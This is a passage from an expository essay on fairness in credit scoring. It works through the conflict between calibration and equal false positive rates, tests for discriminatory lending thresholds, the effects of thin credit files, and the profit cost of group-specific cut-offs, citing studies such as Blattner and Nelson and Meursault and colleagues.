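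The identity helps to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In the 6,150 records that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe, the developer, defended the score by noting that people labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. If the true positive rates had been equal too, the difference in reoffending alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe and its critics at ProPublica could both be right about the figures, because they were measuring different things.

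Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates can harm people. If a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average extra penalty for one group's non-reoffenders equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and the mild penalty. The same arithmetic applies to loans. If a wrongful refusal costs a repayer £1,000, a gap of 10 percentage points costs the average repayer in group B £100 more than the average repayer in group A. The identity shows that a lender must choose between criteria, but the case for one cut-off has to rest on the argument about equal risk.

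### Equal predictive values are not the same as one cut-off

Supporters of one cut-off need not want equal predictive values, although Northpointe's defence might suggest that they should. One cut-off does produce equal predictive values in the two-class case, where 30 per cent of the people the lender refuses would default in each group, as would 5 per cent of those it accepts. This happens only because the model gives just two predicted risks. With a finer score, the people above the cut-off usually have a different average risk in each group, so predictive values differ.

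Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, measured this using FICO credit-score statistics for white and black people. They count repayment as the positive outcome, so the figures here are converted by subtracting theirs from 100 per cent. Their most accurate rule classified 88.19 per cent of people correctly, with these default rates:

| Default rate among | White, most accurate rule | Black, most accurate rule | Both groups, equal predictive values |
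|---|---|---|---|
| People predicted to default | 80% | 87% | 77% |
| People predicted to repay | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Equalising both rates across groups reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, to 86.76 per cent. It also required some randomness in the decisions about white people, because no cut-off alone could produce the required rates. A lender using this rule would sometimes refuse a white applicant and accept a riskier one. Requiring equal predictive values can therefore violate the principle that people at equal risk should get equal decisions, just as requiring equal false positive rates can.

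The loss in accuracy doesn't measure the lender's loss in profit, because accuracy gives the same weight to refusing a repayer as to lending to a defaulter. The most accurate rule therefore accepts anyone more likely to repay than not. A lender that loses more on a default than it gains from repayment would use a much lower cut-off on default risk, and its cost of equalising predictive values could be larger or smaller.

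### Testing the standard at the margin

An auditor could check whether a lender applies one standard by comparing approval rates among similar applicants. But *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) observes that such comparisons generally assume the auditor has all the relevant information about applicants. If the lender considered savings and the auditor has no data on them, a justified difference in approvals can look like discrimination.

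The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at loan outcomes instead. If a lender holds group B to a stricter standard, only unusually safe members of B will get loans, and they should default less often than A's borrowers. An analyst can run this "outcome test" without knowing everything the lender knew. Researchers have used it to study lending, policing and scientific publishing.

However, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that the outcome test also suffers from infra-marginality. Suppose that half of A's applicants have a 2 per cent risk of default and half have 15 per cent, while half of B's have 10 per cent and half have 15. A biased lender uses a cut-off of 20 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B. It accepts everyone in A, of whom 8.5 per cent default, and only the safer half of B, of whom 10 per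 cent default. Because B's borrowers default more often, the outcome test suggests that the lender favours B, even though it refuses B's applicants with a 15 per cent risk and accepts A's with the same risk.

A better test compares default rates among the people whom the lender only just accepted. If it uses the same standard for everyone, these marginal borrowers should default equally often in every group. In the example, the riskiest borrowers it accepts default at a rate of 15 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, which reveals the stricter standard for B. (The finding that marginal Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers defaulted more often than White ones comes from a comparison of this kind.)

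When a lender uses a model with a known cut-off, the marginal borrowers are easy to find. An auditor can take everyone whose predicted risk was between, say, 18 and 20 per cent and compare the groups' default rates. This checks calibration near the cut-off. It needs a lot of data, because few borrowers fall in such a narrow band. With 400 of a group's borrowers in the band and a default rate of 19 per cent, the margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points.

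When people make the decisions, there is no record of how risky each applicant seemed to them. Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a "threshold test", which estimates the cut-offs and the distributions of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments, in which officers search drivers they suspect of carrying drugs or weapons. A lower cut-off is harsher for searches, as it is for loan refusals.

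In Raleigh, officers searched 4 per cent of black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 per cent of the searches of black drivers and 13 per cent of those of white drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers, because searches of them succeeded less often. The threshold test suggested bias against black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for white drivers. Across all 100 departments, the estimated cut-offs were 7 per cent for black drivers, 6 per cent for Hispanic drivers and 15 per cent for white drivers.

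These estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of each group's risk distribution. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented cases that have identical search and success rates but opposite bias. They choose between such possibilities by assuming that differences between races and differences between departments combine in a simple way. They acknowledge that nobody can know which test is right about Raleigh. A lender with a single central office could not use the method as it stands, because it relies on variation between offices.

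### A calibrated score can hide information

A lender can pass the marginal test and still discriminate if it leaves useful information out of its predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse black applicants and predicts default from postcode alone. Within each postcode, black and white people default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The predictions are calibrated, yet the bank refuses black applicants whose income and credit history would have shown they were safe. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that an analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no racial difference, because the bank discriminates by neighbourhood.

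In the two-class case, suppose that the lender ignores whatever separates B's safer applicants from its riskier ones and gives all 1,000 the group's average risk of 17.5 per cent. This score is calibrated, because 17.5 per cent of them would default. With a cut-off of 15 per cent, the lender refuses everyone in B, including 500 people whose risk is only 5 per cent. B's false positive rate rises to 100 per cent while A's stays at 15.6 per cent, so comparing the rates would reveal a problem that checking calibration would miss. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, B's false positive rate under the same score would be zero, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the lender treats B well.

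Corbett-Davies and Goel's standard is one cut-off applied to the best available estimates of risk, so they do not defend the coarse score. A bank that ignores income and credit history does not meet this standard. They add that a designer can also leave out such information through inexperience. This answer is good in principle, but it makes the standard harder to enforce, because an auditor would need to know what information the lender could have used, as well as its scores and the borrowers' repayment records.

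### Default rates and the costs of a decision can change

The identity treats each group's default rate as given. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending partly reflect past discrimination, but argue that this does not make a prediction of someone's present risk inaccurate. They also think lending is less vulnerable to bad data than criminal justice. An arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, and police may arrest one group more readily than another, whereas a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict.

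But a lender can be partly responsible for a default even when it is accurately recorded. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of unfair interest rates, 100 of group B's 400 defaulters would have repaid on A's terms. Those terms would cut B's default rate from 20 to 15 per cent. If the positive predictive value stayed at 40 per cent and the true positive rate at 60 per cent, then by the identity B's false positive rate would fall from 22.5 to 15.9 per cent. A lender that offers B worse terms than A for no good reason therefore cannot fairly treat B's default rate as an outside cause of the gap in false positive rates.

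The harm done by a refusal or a default may also differ between people. If a refusal does more harm to members of a group with little wealth, the argument from welfare supports a higher cut-off for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for this, and say that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They want policymakers to make such choices openly, by setting different cut-offs rather than changing the estimates of risk.

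Their theorem against parity is also weaker when people disagree about aims. The 2023 revision considers a college with limited places that values both academic preparation and diversity. If the college chose a policy to satisfy one of several fairness criteria, it could almost always find another policy that did better on both aims. The revision notes that this result does not extend to equal false positive rates. A policy with equal false positive rates could therefore be among the best compromises available to a lender that cares about wider access as well as repayment.

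### One cut-off needs equally good estimates

A single cut-off on predicted risk is a single standard only if the predictions mean the same thing in every group. In the Broward County data, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would hold women to a stricter standard. The 2023 revision describes the same flaw in a model of diabetes risk that ignores race. A nominal screening cut-off of 1.5 per cent corresponds to an actual risk of about 1 per cent for White patients and 3 per cent for Asian patients, so doctors would miss some Asian patients at fairly high risk.

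Including group membership in the model corrects this kind of error, provided the outcome data are accurate, but it can reduce trust and is sometimes illegal. A lender that leaves group membership out may therefore set a single cut-off but in effect apply a different one to each group, and the marginal test would show the difference.

A calibrated model may still separate safe applicants from risky ones better in one group than in another. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a model's decisions depart from a single standard of risk. It proves that, within a margin and for well-behaved data, a more accurate model departs less from that standard, and that this holds for each group separately. An inaccurate model always departs from it to some degree. So if a lender has poorer records on group B, people in B whose true risk is below the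 cut-off are more likely to get a wrong decision, even though the lender uses the same cut-off for everyone.

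## The case for better information about borrowers

A gap in false positive rates often shows that the lender has poor information about one group. On this view, the remedy is to collect better data rather than change the cut-off.

### What an empty file does

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants with the same true risks. In each group, 800 have a 5 per cent chance of default and 200 have a 30 per cent chance, so 900 would repay. The lender has full files on everyone in A. In B, 400 of the safer applicants and 100 of the riskier ones have empty files, perhaps because they have never borrowed. The lender assigns all 500 a risk score of 10 per cent, the average. The score is still calibrated, since 10 per cent of those 500 would default.

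| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused, cut-off of 8 per cent | 140 of 900 (15.6%) | 520 of 900 (57.8%) |
| Repayers refused, cut-off of 20 per cent | 140 of 900 (15.6%) | 70 of 900 (7.8%) |
| Defaulters refused, cut-off of 8 per cent | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Defaulters refused, cut-off of 20 per cent | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

With a cut-off of 8 per cent, the lender refuses everyone with an empty file, including 450 people who would repay. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, it accepts them all, and B's false positive rate is half of A's. Being accepted does not help the 30 people with empty files and high risks who then default. Poor information pulls predicted risks towards the group's average, so it raises the false positive rate when that average is above the cut-off and can lower it otherwise.

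The example also shows why more data might be a better remedy than a different cut-off. To bring B's rate down from 57.8 to 15.6 per cent without new information, the lender would have to accept about 422 of the 500 people with empty files, chosen at random. Of these, 380 would repay and 42 would default. If the lender could fill in the files, it would accept the 400 safer people, of whom the same number would repay and only 20 would default.

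### Why uncertainty hurts the group with more defaults

In practice, groups often differ in their default rates as well as their files. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proves a theorem about this case. The paper counts repayment as the positive outcome, so the results here are restated for default. Suppose that B defaults more often than A, and that the lender makes some mistakes of both kinds in each group. B's false positive rate can be as low as A's only if at least one of these conditions holds:

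- B makes up a larger share of the people approved than of the people who would repay.
- Decisions about B are more accurate. People refused in B default more often than those refused in A, and people approved in B repay at least as often as those approved in A.

The proof starts from an identity that holds in each group:

share of repayers approved = share of approved who repay × (approval rate ÷ repayment rate)

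If the first condition fails, the ratio in brackets is no higher for B than for A. B's repayers can then do as well as A's only if the people approved in B repay at least as often as those approved in A. A matching identity for refusals gives the other half of the second condition.

In the running example of 12,000 borrowers, B makes up 14.1 per cent of those approved and 15.1 per cent of repayers. Of the borrowers approved in B, 91.4 per cent repay, against 95.3 per cent in A. Neither condition holds, so B's false positive rate must be higher than A's.

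Reich links the first condition to affirmative action, which lowers the standard for B, and the second to "affirmative information", which means collecting more data about B. Better data can also achieve parity through the first condition, without lowering standards. In the earlier variation where better predictions cut B's false positive rate to 10 per cent, B's share of approvals rises to 15.5 per cent, which meets the first condition. The second fails because people approved in B still repay less often than those in A.

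A simple model shows the mechanism. Each applicant has a "repayment ability" and repays if it is above zero. The score is the lender's best estimate of that ability, and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. With normal distributions, the average score of people whose true ability is a is

γa + (1 − γ) × group average

Suppose the average ability is 0 in A and −1 in B, and γ is 0.5 in both. Applicants with an ability of 1 get an average score of 0.5 in A and 0 in B. If better data raised γ to 0.8 for B alone, the average score of these applicants in B would rise to 0.6.

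A very selective lender that approved only scores above 1 would refuse 71 per cent of A's repayers and 91 per cent of B's when γ is 0.5 in both groups. Raising γ to 0.8 for B would cut B's figure to 77 per cent. B needs better data than A to reach parity at this cut-off because its average is lower. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar result for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. The score separated outcomes equally well in both groups, but the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate at every common cut-off.

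Reich also tested the idea on an American census survey, using people's answers to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 89 per cent of people with at most a high-school education paid, against 93 per cent of the rest. A lender using a score based on assets, debt and income would have refused a larger share of payers in the less-educated group than in the other group at every cut-off. The score's mean squared error for the less-educated group was 0.098, roughly what a lender would get by giving everyone in the group the same 11 per cent risk, so it did little to distinguish those who would pay from those who wouldn't.

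Adding data on these people's finances, family structure, food security and use of social programmes reduced the error to 0.092. Reich compared this with a separate, more lenient cut-off for the less-educated group. At first, the separate cut-off did more to help members of that group who would repay a loan. But once the simulated lender reset its cut-offs to maximise profit, the extra data helped them more unless defaults cost the lender little, and it hardly affected the better-educated group. The simulation leaves out the cost of collecting the data.

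### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring the score to be calibrated and the lender's decisions based on it to have equal error rates. They assume that the lender applies one known cut-off to everybody.

The designer first chooses whom the lender should accept. In each group, the people accepted must default at a rate no higher than the cut-off, and the people refused must default at a rate above it. The designer can then score each person by the average risk of everyone in their group with the same intended decision. These scores are calibrated, and a lender that applies the cut-off to them will make the intended decisions.

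In the empty-file example with a cut-off of 8 per cent, the designer could combine B's 400 known safe applicants with 422 of those with empty files. About 62 of these 822 people would default, so each gets a score of 7.6 per cent. The other 178 applicants with empty files get a score of 21 per cent. The lender accepts the first set and refuses the second, which makes B's false positive rate equal to A's. The full method keeps more detail. It finds the error rates that cost the lender least, then solves a linear programme to find the most accurate calibrated score that produces those rates.

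However, the lender accepts people with a 10 per cent risk only because the score mixes them with people at 5 per cent. If it could see which applicants had empty files, it would refuse them. The method therefore withholds information from the lender, which is in tension with the case for better information. The method also needs reasonably good data to work. If three quarters of B's files were empty, the combined risk would be 8.8 per cent, and the lender could reach parity only by refusing more of A's repayers.

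Reich and Vijaykumar tried the method on the same survey, for a lender that loses ten times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. They equalised only the error rate among borrowers who repay. The false positive rates in the table are 100 per cent minus their true positive rates.

| Score | Better-educated | Less-educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited data | 39.7% | 48.2% | 0.591 |
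| All data | 20.5% | 33.9% | 0.517 |
| All data, rates equalised | 27.3% | 27.3% | 0.532 |

The equalised score is better for both groups' repayers, and for the lender, than a score that leaves out sensitive features. This is good evidence against omitting data to make a score fairer. Without equalisation, though, the extra data widened the gap in false positive rates from 8.5 to 13.4 points, because the better-educated group gained more from them. A supervisor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the score without the extra data, even though it refused more repayers in both groups.

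### How much less lenders know about some groups

Blattner and Nelson provide the main evidence on real credit scores. They linked the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans to a marketing dataset, estimated people's race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and tested how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted default among mortgage applicants.

To include applicants who had been refused a mortgage, the researchers looked at whether people fell 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans. Among approved borrowers who defaulted on a mortgage, only 35 per cent also defaulted on one of these other loans. That is a looser match than Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests when it describes repayment of other loans as correlating very closely with mortgage default. The results are therefore about default on consumer credit, and only indirectly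 about mortgages.

The score ranked applicants less accurately if they were from a minority or had low incomes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its accuracy was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7 per cent below the 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for the quarter with the lowest incomes, 9 per cent below the 0.868 for everyone else.

The cause could be the data, or it could be a model that fits the majority and misses patterns specific to smaller groups. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 credit-file variables. With boosted decision trees, the model's ranking ability differed by 0.047 between minority and other applicants. The model was not the cause, since the difference stayed almost the same when they fitted a separate model for each group (0.048) or gave the groups equal weight in training (0.046).

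Differences in the files explained much more. The score ranked people with one or two accounts much less accurately (0.72) than people with 10 to 14 (0.85), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made files less informative. Differences in file length, default history and types of loan accounted for 46 per cent of the shortfall for minority applicants and 53 per cent for low-income ones. Most of the rest arose among people who had never defaulted, possibly because minority and low-income applicants have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to foresee. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

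Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for others:

| | Minority, before | Minority, after | Low-income, before | Low-income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Inefficient refusals | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Inefficient approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

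An "inefficient refusal" occurs when a lender refuses someone whose true risk was low enough for a loan. It differs from a false positive as defined here because it does not depend on whether the person would have repaid.

Equal precision cut the shortfall in approvals for minority applicants from 17.1 to 9.1 points, in line with the claim in the paper's abstract that it could cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half. The claim is wrong for low-income applicants, whose shortfall fell only from 17.8 to 17.0 points and who had more inefficient refusals than before. Better information mainly stopped lenders from approving low-income applicants who were too risky.

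### Can a better model make up for thin files?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the conclusion that better algorithms would do little for these groups. They used records from Experian, another credit bureau, on a panel of one million households. Their model combines a neural network with boosted trees and uses only the kinds of information that ordinary credit scores may use. They tested it on data from two years after the training data.

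| Ability to rank borrowers | Conventional score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority / others | 0.802 / 0.864 | 0.881 / 0.910 |
| Lowest-income fifth / others | 0.735 / 0.867 | 0.855 / 0.908 |
| Under 30 / others | 0.824 / 0.865 | 0.881 / 0.913 |

The new model ranked borrowers in every group more accurately and cut the shortfall in accuracy for minority borrowers by about half. It did much better on thin files and files with past defaults, which suggests that conventional scores don't use all the information in those files.

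The two studies made different comparisons, so they disagree less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson mainly tested whether a modern model improves when it treats the groups separately, while Albanesi and Vamossy tested whether a modern model beats a conventional score. Blattner and Nelson's boosted trees also beat VantageScore, by slightly more for minority applicants, whose shortfall narrowed only from 0.055 to 0.047.

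The populations differ too. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, including the roughly 8 per cent who were already 90 days behind on a debt. Few lenders would consider lending to these people, whose defaults are easy to predict, so the improvement for actual applicants may be smaller.

Neither study reports false positive rates, but Albanesi and Vamossy show how repayers moved in the ranking. In the full sample, minority repayers gained about 2 percentiles relative to other repayers. Among people the researchers could match to mortgage records, minority repayers lost about 1 percentile relative to other repayers. Albanesi and Vamossy say this is because a mortgage raises a conventional score but counts for less in their model.

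The definition of "minority" also changed between the samples, which could account for part of the difference. In the full sample, it meant living in a postcode where most residents were Black or Hispanic, while in the matched sample it referred to the borrower's own race or ethnicity. Moving up a percentile or two also makes no difference to a repayer unless it takes them across the cut-off.

### Separating risk from missing information

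If a lender could say how much of a gap came from real differences in risk and how much from missing information, it would know how much better data could achieve. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide the difference between two groups' prediction errors into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- **Bias** arises when the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups. A more flexible model can reduce it.
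- **Variance** arises when a model depends too much on the particular people in its training data, often because there are few of them. Records on more people can reduce it.
- **Noise** is the error that would remain with the best possible model of the recorded features. Only new features can reduce it.

The empty-file example is a case of noise. Records on another million people with empty files would not help the lender, because it would still have no information to tell them apart.

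But a difference in noise between groups does not prove that information is missing. Even when a lender knows someone's risk of default, r, exactly, the expected squared error is r(1 − r), which is 0.0475 at a risk of 5 per cent and 0.21 at 30 per cent. A group with a larger share of people at 30 per cent rather than 5 per cent therefore has more noise, even if the lender has complete information about everyone.

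Separating the two requires comparing the lender's actual false positive rates with those it would have if it knew everyone's true risk. Suppose that group B has 500 applicants at each level of risk, as in the earlier example of how one cut-off produces a gap, and that half the applicants at each level have empty files. The lender assigns those people the group's average risk of 17.5 per cent. Group A is the same as in the earlier example, and all its applicants have full files.

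| | Cut-off of 15 per cent | Cut-off of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A's false positive rate | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| B's, if all files were full | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| B's, with half the files empty | 71.2% | 21.2% |
| Gap | 55.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Part due to risk | 26.9 points | 26.9 points |
| Part due to missing information | 28.8 points | −21.2 points |

With the higher cut-off, the two parts largely cancel. An auditor who saw a gap of 5.7 points might conclude that the lender had little to explain, even though the lender knew nothing about half of B's applicants.

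A lender can measure the effect of new data by adding them to its model and seeing how the gap in false positive rates changes for the same people. But because nobody knows the true risks, the lender can't tell whether the remaining gap is due to risk or to information it still lacks.

Adjusting for default rates does not solve the problem, because groups with the same default rate can still have different false positive rates. This can happen when information is missing, as in the empty-file example, or when one group's true risks are more spread out. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) also warns that accepting any gap that rises with the difference in base rates can excuse huge disparities. It proposes an allowable gap that depends on that difference and on how much reducing the gap would harm social welfare.

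Blattner and Nelson come closest to a real separation. Banks lend more just before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas, so the researchers could estimate how often the extra (marginal) borrowers defaulted. If lenders knew nothing about applicants, marginal borrowers would be no riskier than average ones, so the size of the difference in risk indicates how much lenders know. To turn this into a distribution of true risks, the researchers had to assume that risks and errors follow normal distributions. The increase in lending was also only weakly detectable for low-income borrowers, which makes the simulated results for them less reliable.

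### When more data widens the gap

Filling in B's files would close the gap in the first example, where the groups have the same true risks. In the second example, with a cut-off of 20 per cent, it would widen the gap from 5.7 to 26.9 percentage points. Better data makes predicted risks more spread out, so some people move above the cut-off and others move below it. Many of those who cross a lenient cut-off were getting loans only because the lender did not know their risk, and most of them would have repaid. Reich acknowledges that in such cases better data may help a group less, or even count against it.

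Removing data can narrow a gap without helping anyone, as Boddupalli found with the LendingClub loans. In that study, the rate of missed defaults, the opposite error from a false positive, differed by 16.9 points between low- and high-income borrowers. Removing income and the loan's interest rate from the inputs shrank the gap to 3.6 points, mostly because the share of low-income defaulters the model caught fell by 10 points, to 62.8 per cent.

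Collecting data also costs money. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that whether a difference in error rates reflects badly on a decision-maker depends partly on whether removing it would be worth the cost to society. For people with empty credit files, the missing data may not exist until somebody lends to them. Blattner and Nelson point out that this can perpetuate the problem, because people who cannot borrow do not build the records that would help them borrow later. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could experiment by lending to people with fairly low scores and seeing who repays, as some fintech companies already do.

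In the first example, someone with an empty file has a predicted risk of 10 per cent, and the cut-off is 8. If they repay one loan and their true risk stays the same, the estimate falls to 8.9 per cent, which is still too high. A second repaid loan brings it just below 8. The lender would therefore expect to lose money on the first two loans, and once the repayments appeared on the borrower's credit file, a competitor could offer the third.

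## What equalising the rates costs, and whom it helps

A lender that cannot get better data about a group can still close the gap in false positive rates by giving that group its own cut-off. More people in the group who would repay then get loans, but so do more who would default, and the lender usually earns less. Estimates of the cost come from calculations on past credit records, not from lenders that changed their rules.

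### Setting each group's cut-off

Hardt and colleagues derive the cut-offs from a score that the lender already has. The lender takes past borrowers who repaid and ranks those in each group by predicted risk. For a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it sets each group's cut-off so that 10 per cent of that group's repayers have a predicted risk above it and would be refused. The cut-offs usually differ between groups.

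If many people share a score, there may be no cut-off at which the lender refuses exactly the right proportion. It then has to draw lots among the people with that score. With a finely graded score, the lender can equalise false positive rates without a lottery, but it may still need one to equalise true positive rates as well.

The lender also has to choose the common rate. Lowering it slightly means lending to the same extra share of repayers in every group. If predictions are calibrated, each extra repayer at a cut-off of c comes with c ÷ (1 − c) extra defaulters. Let m be the gain on a repaid loan, l the loss on a default and n the number of repayers in a group. Profit is highest when the extra gains and losses balance across both groups together:

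n(A) × c(A)/(1 − c(A)) + n(B) × c(B)/(1 − c(B)) = (n(A) + n(B)) × m/l

If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, a single cut-off would be a 20 per cent predicted risk of default. If the lender uses two cut-offs to equalise the false positive rates, one is below 20 per cent and the other above it. For a lender with 9,000 repayers in group A and 1,600 in group B, a cut-off of 19 per cent for A would be paired with one of about 25 per cent for B. B's cut-off moves much further because moving A's affects far more loans.

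The method needs only the score, group and outcome of each past borrower, so the lender does not have to retrain its model, but it does have to know each new applicant's group. If the lender ranks only people who received loans, it equalises the rates among borrowers and may leave a gap among applicants. Hardt and colleagues advise lenders to invest in better data first, and to use separate cut-offs only when that is no longer an option.

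### Changing the model instead

A lender can also try to narrow the gap while it builds the model. Kozodoi and colleagues compare several ways of doing so.

**Reweighting** changes how much each past borrower counts in the training data. Group B's repayers make up 13.3 per cent of the 12,000 borrowers in the running example, but would make up 14.7 per cent if repayment were unrelated to group. Each of them therefore counts as 14.7 ÷ 13.3, or 1.10 borrowers, while each of B's defaulters counts as 0.58. In the reweighted data, both groups default at 11.7 per cent. This pushes the model towards equal refusal rates, so any change in the false positive rates is a side effect.

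A constraint during training penalises the model for unfair predictions as well as inaccurate ones. One version adds a penalty that grows as predictions reveal more about group membership. Another trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's prediction and the actual outcome, and penalises the first model when the second succeeds. The first model satisfies equalised odds if its prediction adds no information about the person's group once the outcome is known.

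These methods can produce a model that doesn't need an applicant's group as an input when it makes a decision. But they give less control over the error rates, because a penalty only pushes the rates towards equality, whereas separate cut-offs can set them directly.

### What happens in the two-class example

The earlier example with two levels of risk shows who gains and loses. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and the lender refuses everyone with a 30 per cent risk of default (200 people in A and 500 in B). The table compares three rules and adds a profit figure, which counts 1 for each repaid loan and −4 for each default.

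| | One cut-off | Equal false positive rates | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's riskier applicants who get loans | 0 of 500 | 317 of 500 | 99 of 500 |
| A's safer applicants whom the lender refuses | 0 of 800 | 0 of 800 | 175 of 800 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 15.6% / 42.4% | 15.6% / 15.6% | 34.0% / 34.0% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 60.0% / 85.7% | 60.0% / 31.4% | 68.8% / 68.8% |
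| Profit | 975 | 817 | 794 |

To bring B's false positive rate down to A's, the lender has to approve 63.3 per cent of B's riskier applicants. These applicants all have the same predicted risk, so the lender chooses among them by lottery. As a result, 22.2 per cent of all B's applicants repay a loan they would not otherwise have had, and another 9.5 per cent get such a loan and default.

Equalising the false positive rates leaves a gap between the groups' false negative rates. The lender now catches 31.4 per cent of B's defaulters, down from 85.7 per cent, while still catching 60 per cent of A's. B's overall refusal rate falls to 18.3 per cent, below A's 20 per cent, even though B has more high-risk applicants. An applicant with a 30 per cent risk now has a better than even chance of a loan in group B and no chance in group A.

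Profit falls by 16 per cent. Raising A's false positive rate to B's level instead would reduce profit by about 20 per cent and help nobody in B. Under equalised odds, the lender has to refuse 175 of A's safest applicants at random to make its predictions for A as poor as those for B. This reduces profit by 19 per cent and leaves repayers in both groups worse off than under equal false positive rates.

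Parity is expensive here because everyone the lender newly approves has a 30 per cent risk of default, well above its break-even point of 20 per cent. With a finer score, the lender could first approve people whose risk is just above 20 per cent, and would lose very little on them. Hardt and colleagues estimated a 7.2 per cent loss in profit using a finer score, but they also used an unusually broad definition of default.

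### An estimate from American credit records

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, estimated the cost for lower-income areas of the United States. They used a 1 per cent sample of a credit-bureau panel that covers 5 per cent of Americans with a credit file. An area counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80 per cent of the median for the surrounding city or state. Among people who were up to date with their payments, 14.0 per cent in lower-income areas and 7.8 per cent elsewhere fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within two years.

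The researchers built two kinds of credit score, a logistic regression and the more flexible XGBoost, and left location out of both. They trained each on two years of data and tested it on a later two-year period, repeating this for eight periods between 2004 and 2019. They then imagined a lender choosing the cut-off that maximised

profit = repaid loans − 4 × defaulted loans

They chose 4 as a middle value for the multiplier. They say a lender may need six good accounts to make up for one written-off account in a low-risk credit card portfolio, and about three in a high-risk one.

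Meursault and colleagues count repayment as the positive outcome, so the false positive rates here are 100 per cent minus their true positive rates. In the training data for the last period, with XGBoost and one cut-off for all areas, the lender refused about 15 per cent of repayers in lower-income areas and 9 per cent elsewhere. To close this gap of 6 percentage points, the researchers made the cut-off more lenient in lower-income areas and kept it unchanged elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues' method, by contrast, would have made the cut-off elsewhere slightly stricter. The researchers' simpler rule costs the lender more, but no applicant loses a loan because of it.

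In the later test periods, closing the gap in false positive rates cost about 0.6 per cent of profit, and closing a third or two thirds of it cost less. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost gained more than closing the whole gap cost, so a lender that made both changes would increase its profit and have no gap. If the highest profit in the study is 1,000, logistic regression with one cut-off earned just under 990, and XGBoost with equal false positive rates earned just under 995.

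This is good news for a lender that still uses the older model, but one that already uses the better model would still give up the 0.6 per cent to achieve parity. A lender about to adopt the better model could keep the whole gain by retaining a single cut-off. The better model would not close the gap by itself. The Philadelphia Fed reports that more advanced models improve predictions in both kinds of area without reducing the difference between them.

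The study's figures for borrowers are inconsistent with its figure for profit. With equal rates, the share of people in lower-income areas who get a loan and repay it rises from 58.6 to 68.2 per cent, and the share who get one and default rises from 2.3 to 4.1 per cent. Profit is defined as repaid loans minus four times defaults, so it should rise by 9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 for every 100 people in these areas, but the reported profit falls. Results in other areas do not change, so they cannot explain the discrepancy. The exact cost is therefore uncertain, though the effect on total profit is plausibly small because only about a fifth of the people studied live in lower-income areas.

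The researchers also assume that someone who kept up with existing debts would have repaid the imaginary new loan. If that is too optimistic, the extra loans would lead to more defaults than the researchers predict.

The journal version, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *One threshold doesn't fit all*, again concludes that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost to lenders. The authors suggest trying separate cut-offs in special lending programmes for underserved borrowers. (In the working paper they leave open whether American law would allow such cut-offs in ordinary lending.)

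The Philadelphia Fed's *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously* gives the example of a lender that lowers its minimum credit score from 700 to 650 in lower-income areas. The stated aim is to give the same decision to people who are about equally likely to repay. But if a score of 670 means the same risk everywhere, this lender would approve an applicant with that score in a lower-income area and refuse an equally risky applicant in a richer one.

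### Larger losses in a comparison of methods

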